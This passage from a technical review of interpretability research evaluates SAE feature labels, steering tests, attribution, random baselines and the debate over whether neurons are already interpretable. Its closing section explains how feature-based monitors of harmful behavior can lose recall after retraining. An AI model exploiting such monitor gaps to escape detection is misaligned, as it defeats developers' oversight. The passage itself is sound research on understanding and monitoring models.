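| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The labels did reasonably well on activation and badly on manipulation. An average faithfulness of 0.17 could mean that a sixth of the features control their concept perfectly or that all of them have a weak effect, and the averages alone don't show how many features did well on both tests. Taking the best of several steering strengths without a matched control raises the score, while counting features that suppress their concept as zero lowers it. Puri and colleagues also didn't check whether the steered text still made sense.

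Poor labels explain some of the weakness. In a separate comparison, labels based on the tokens a feature promotes scored higher on faithfulness than labels based on activating examples (0.29 against 0.21), but lower on clarity (0.38 against 0.57). Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same trade-off. Imprecise wording also contributed. One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt", so passages written from the label failed to activate it.

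The gap between 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for SAE features reflects how the researchers manipulated them as well as differences between the units themselves. The researchers multiplied each neuron's existing activation by a range of factors, which does little where the neuron is nearly inactive, whereas for SAE features they used multiples of the highest activation found in ordinary text.

### When a high score predicts the wrong effect

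Many researchers choose features by how closely their activation correlates with some behavior. Guo and colleagues measured how much such a score can differ from the effect of steering. For each task, such as naming a country's capital or simple addition, they took the ten features with the largest regression coefficients. A coefficient is the rise in the standardized log-probability of the right answer per unit of the feature's strength, across ordinary prompts. They then steered each feature slightly up and down on new prompts and measured the actual rise per unit.

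| Model | Feature-task pairs | Typical ratio of coefficient to steering effect | Pairs with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90 | 130 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 270 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 400 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 300 | 40% |

For GPT-2, the sign of the coefficient was no better than chance. One cause is that features vary together. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but only the second influences the answer. A regression on the first gives it a coefficient of 1, but steering it alone has no effect. Splitting and absorption can create such correlated features.

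Attribution did much better. It uses the same gradients as the ablation predictions described earlier, written $\nabla F$ for the output $F$. For a feature with decoder direction $d_j$, the attribution per unit of steering is the average over prompts of

$$d_j \cdot \nabla F.$$

Attribution had the right sign for all 380 pairs. This was an easy test, since the steering typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, and a gradient should be accurate for so small a step. In a harder test, the displacement was as large as the feature's maximum activation, and attribution still had the right sign for 93% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the model. When the displacement was five times the maximum, attribution was off by more than half for 39% to 60% of the pairs.

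Attribution is also better at ranking features by their steering effect. Guo and colleagues compared how scores ranked a set of candidate features in 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first in 16 cases, the importance score that had produced the candidates did so in three, and the regression coefficient did so in one. Templeton and colleagues had also found that attribution predicts the effects of ablation better than activation does.

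These experiments measured the probability of a correct answer, so they don't test whether a label names the right concept. They are evidence against using a strong association to predict the effect of steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports further evidence from several steering methods and tasks, where choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering. Features with directions close to that of a trained probe steered about equally well, which suggests including related features produced by feature splitting as candidates.

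### Random baselines

A feature that scores well on both activation and effect may still reveal little about what the language model learned. Two kinds of random baseline test for this, and they give different reasons for doubt.

In the first kind, the language model is real but part of the SAE is random. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values, and these SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones on several tests. This is a serious problem for the idea that SAE training discovers the model's own units, but less of one for the two-part criterion, which applies to a feature however someone found it. A feature from a partly random SAE passes if it reliably activates on coffee and manipulating it changes how much the model writes about coffee.

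A controlled steering test should make that hard when the decoder directions are frozen, because steering with such a feature means steering in a random direction, just as a matched control does. A close match by chance is also unlikely. Among 32,768 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept's direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.065 with it. Comparable scores for a whole SAE, or for groups of features working together, therefore don't rule out large differences between single features.

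The second kind of baseline uses an ordinary SAE but a language model with random weights. The usual summary scores often don't show whether an SAE's features come from anything the model learned. One proposed explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. A feature for the word "coffee" could arise this way.

The main reply is that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but averages hide them among features for single words. That seems right, but it means an SAE's good average score is no evidence about any particular feature. The manipulation test helps because a network with random weights doesn't write text in which a concept could appear, so none of its features can pass. In a trained model, though, an early feature could detect "coffee" from the incoming vector alone and still pass, because later layers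 have learned to use that vector. Passing would then be evidence of learning only in the later layers.

Different comparisons separate these possibilities:

| Doubt | Comparison | Result that would remove the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The concept was already in the tokens | An SAE trained in the same way on a network with random weights | The trained model's feature is clearly better at separating passages that share words but differ in the concept |
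| SAE training added nothing | An SAE with the same part frozen at random | The fully trained feature does clearly better on the same concept, under the same steering test |
| The intervention can't work in this model | Directions computed from labeled data, on a task that researchers already understand | The labeled directions control the output |

To make the first two comparisons fair, researchers should search all the random SAE's features with the same texts, then test the best one on new texts.

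Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) made the third kind of comparison, testing SAE features against a supervised dictionary (a set of directions computed from labeled data) on a task with a known solution. If the supervised directions control the output and the SAE features don't, the problem is the SAE. If neither does, the problem may be the intervention. Makelov (2024) reported that SAE features matched supervised ones for steering on indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". This is encouraging, but researchers understand few tasks this well, and none of them involves a concept as open-ended as sycophancy.

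### The claim that neurons are already clean

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the evidence, Cammarata included.

Its main estimate comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles", because a neuron can play a different role on each side. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

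The method relies on looking for a single description before deciding that a neuron is mixed. For example, the neuron for cat faces and car fronts turns out to respond to V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it is also active on pool tables but not on the face of a dobermann or a snail's shell. These cases make the new description more convincing because they go beyond the images that made the neuron famous. A neuron in another model was active on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. The strings and the Bengali also turned out to be "pr" words once they were decoded and translated.

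According to the same article, Cammarata used current AI tools and found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL. The figure for that model was 1.7% in 2023. The blogger thezvi, who considers the work important but overhyped, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the standard for counting a neuron as understood has also changed.

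That standard is the main point of dispute. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. One example is a neuron that began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains how the meanings are related, but a tester using the rule "contains 'iy'" would count every "do it yourself" as a false activation, and one using "home improvement" would count most of the other activations as false.

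A flexible search for one meaning can also succeed too often. In the BERT experiment described earlier, annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions. An audit like this needs random directions as a control, and the auditors should not know which units are real. The technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does include random-direction baselines.

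Under the two-part criterion, "one main job" is mostly a claim about precision. If nearly all of a pole's activations fit one description, that description has high precision, though the offshoots reduce it. The claim doesn't establish high recall, since a V-shape neuron may miss many V shapes. It also doesn't establish that changing the neuron changes the concept in the output. The companion paper evaluates descriptions by detection, simulation, sorting activations into types and writing new inputs. All four concern when a neuron is active, although the last can give some evidence about recall. Tigges and colleagues also study what neurons do within circuits, which is closer to the manipulation part of the criterion.

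Another criticism is that explaining a single prediction of a large model could involve a great many neurons, even if each had one clear job. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of its most active neurons a model must retain at each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold.

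### Neurons judged by what they write

Two posts by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program supply some of the missing evidence on manipulation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons by what they add to the residual stream, and tested those interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

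One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why the choice of concept matters. It promotes the token "John" in answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in answers about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, and its automated label doesn't mention John, but it promotes the same token in both cases. A tester could define the concept as "the answer is John" and then measure precision, recall and the effect of ablation.

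In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs. At detecting harmful text, these neurons mostly outperformed keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled data. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Because the neurons were selected, the results don't show how common such neurons are. They do mean that an SAE feature should now outperform a well-chosen neuron before anyone credits the SAE with finding something the model's own neurons don't provide.

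### Control first, or detection for its own sake

Researchers disagree about which part of the criterion should take priority. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the field should prioritize predicting and controlling a model's output. The evidence on steering supports this conclusion, since labels that fit a feature's activations often fail to predict its effects. A developer who relies on such a label to remove a harmful behavior may remove something else or nothing. Output is also easier to check, because two people can agree that a model has stopped giving dangerous advice without agreeing on what any feature means.

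Others think a feature that detects a concept can be useful even if steering with it does nothing. For example, a feature that reliably activates on fraudulent requests could still alert a human reviewer. Shone and Dunlap's detection results fit this view, since their neurons needed no labeled training data. Guo and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that activation scores remain useful for finding candidate features, but that claims about an intervention need evidence from that intervention.

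Much of the disagreement depends on what the feature is for. For monitoring, precision and recall matter more than control. Whether a feature is worth using also depends on whether something simpler works better, as trained classifiers usually did in the comparison with neurons, and whether the feature would keep working after the model changes. If the model's harmful behavior doesn't depend on the feature, further training could stop the feature from activating without removing the behavior. A monitor built on a feature that fails the manipulation test therefore needs its recall measured again whenever the developer updates the model.
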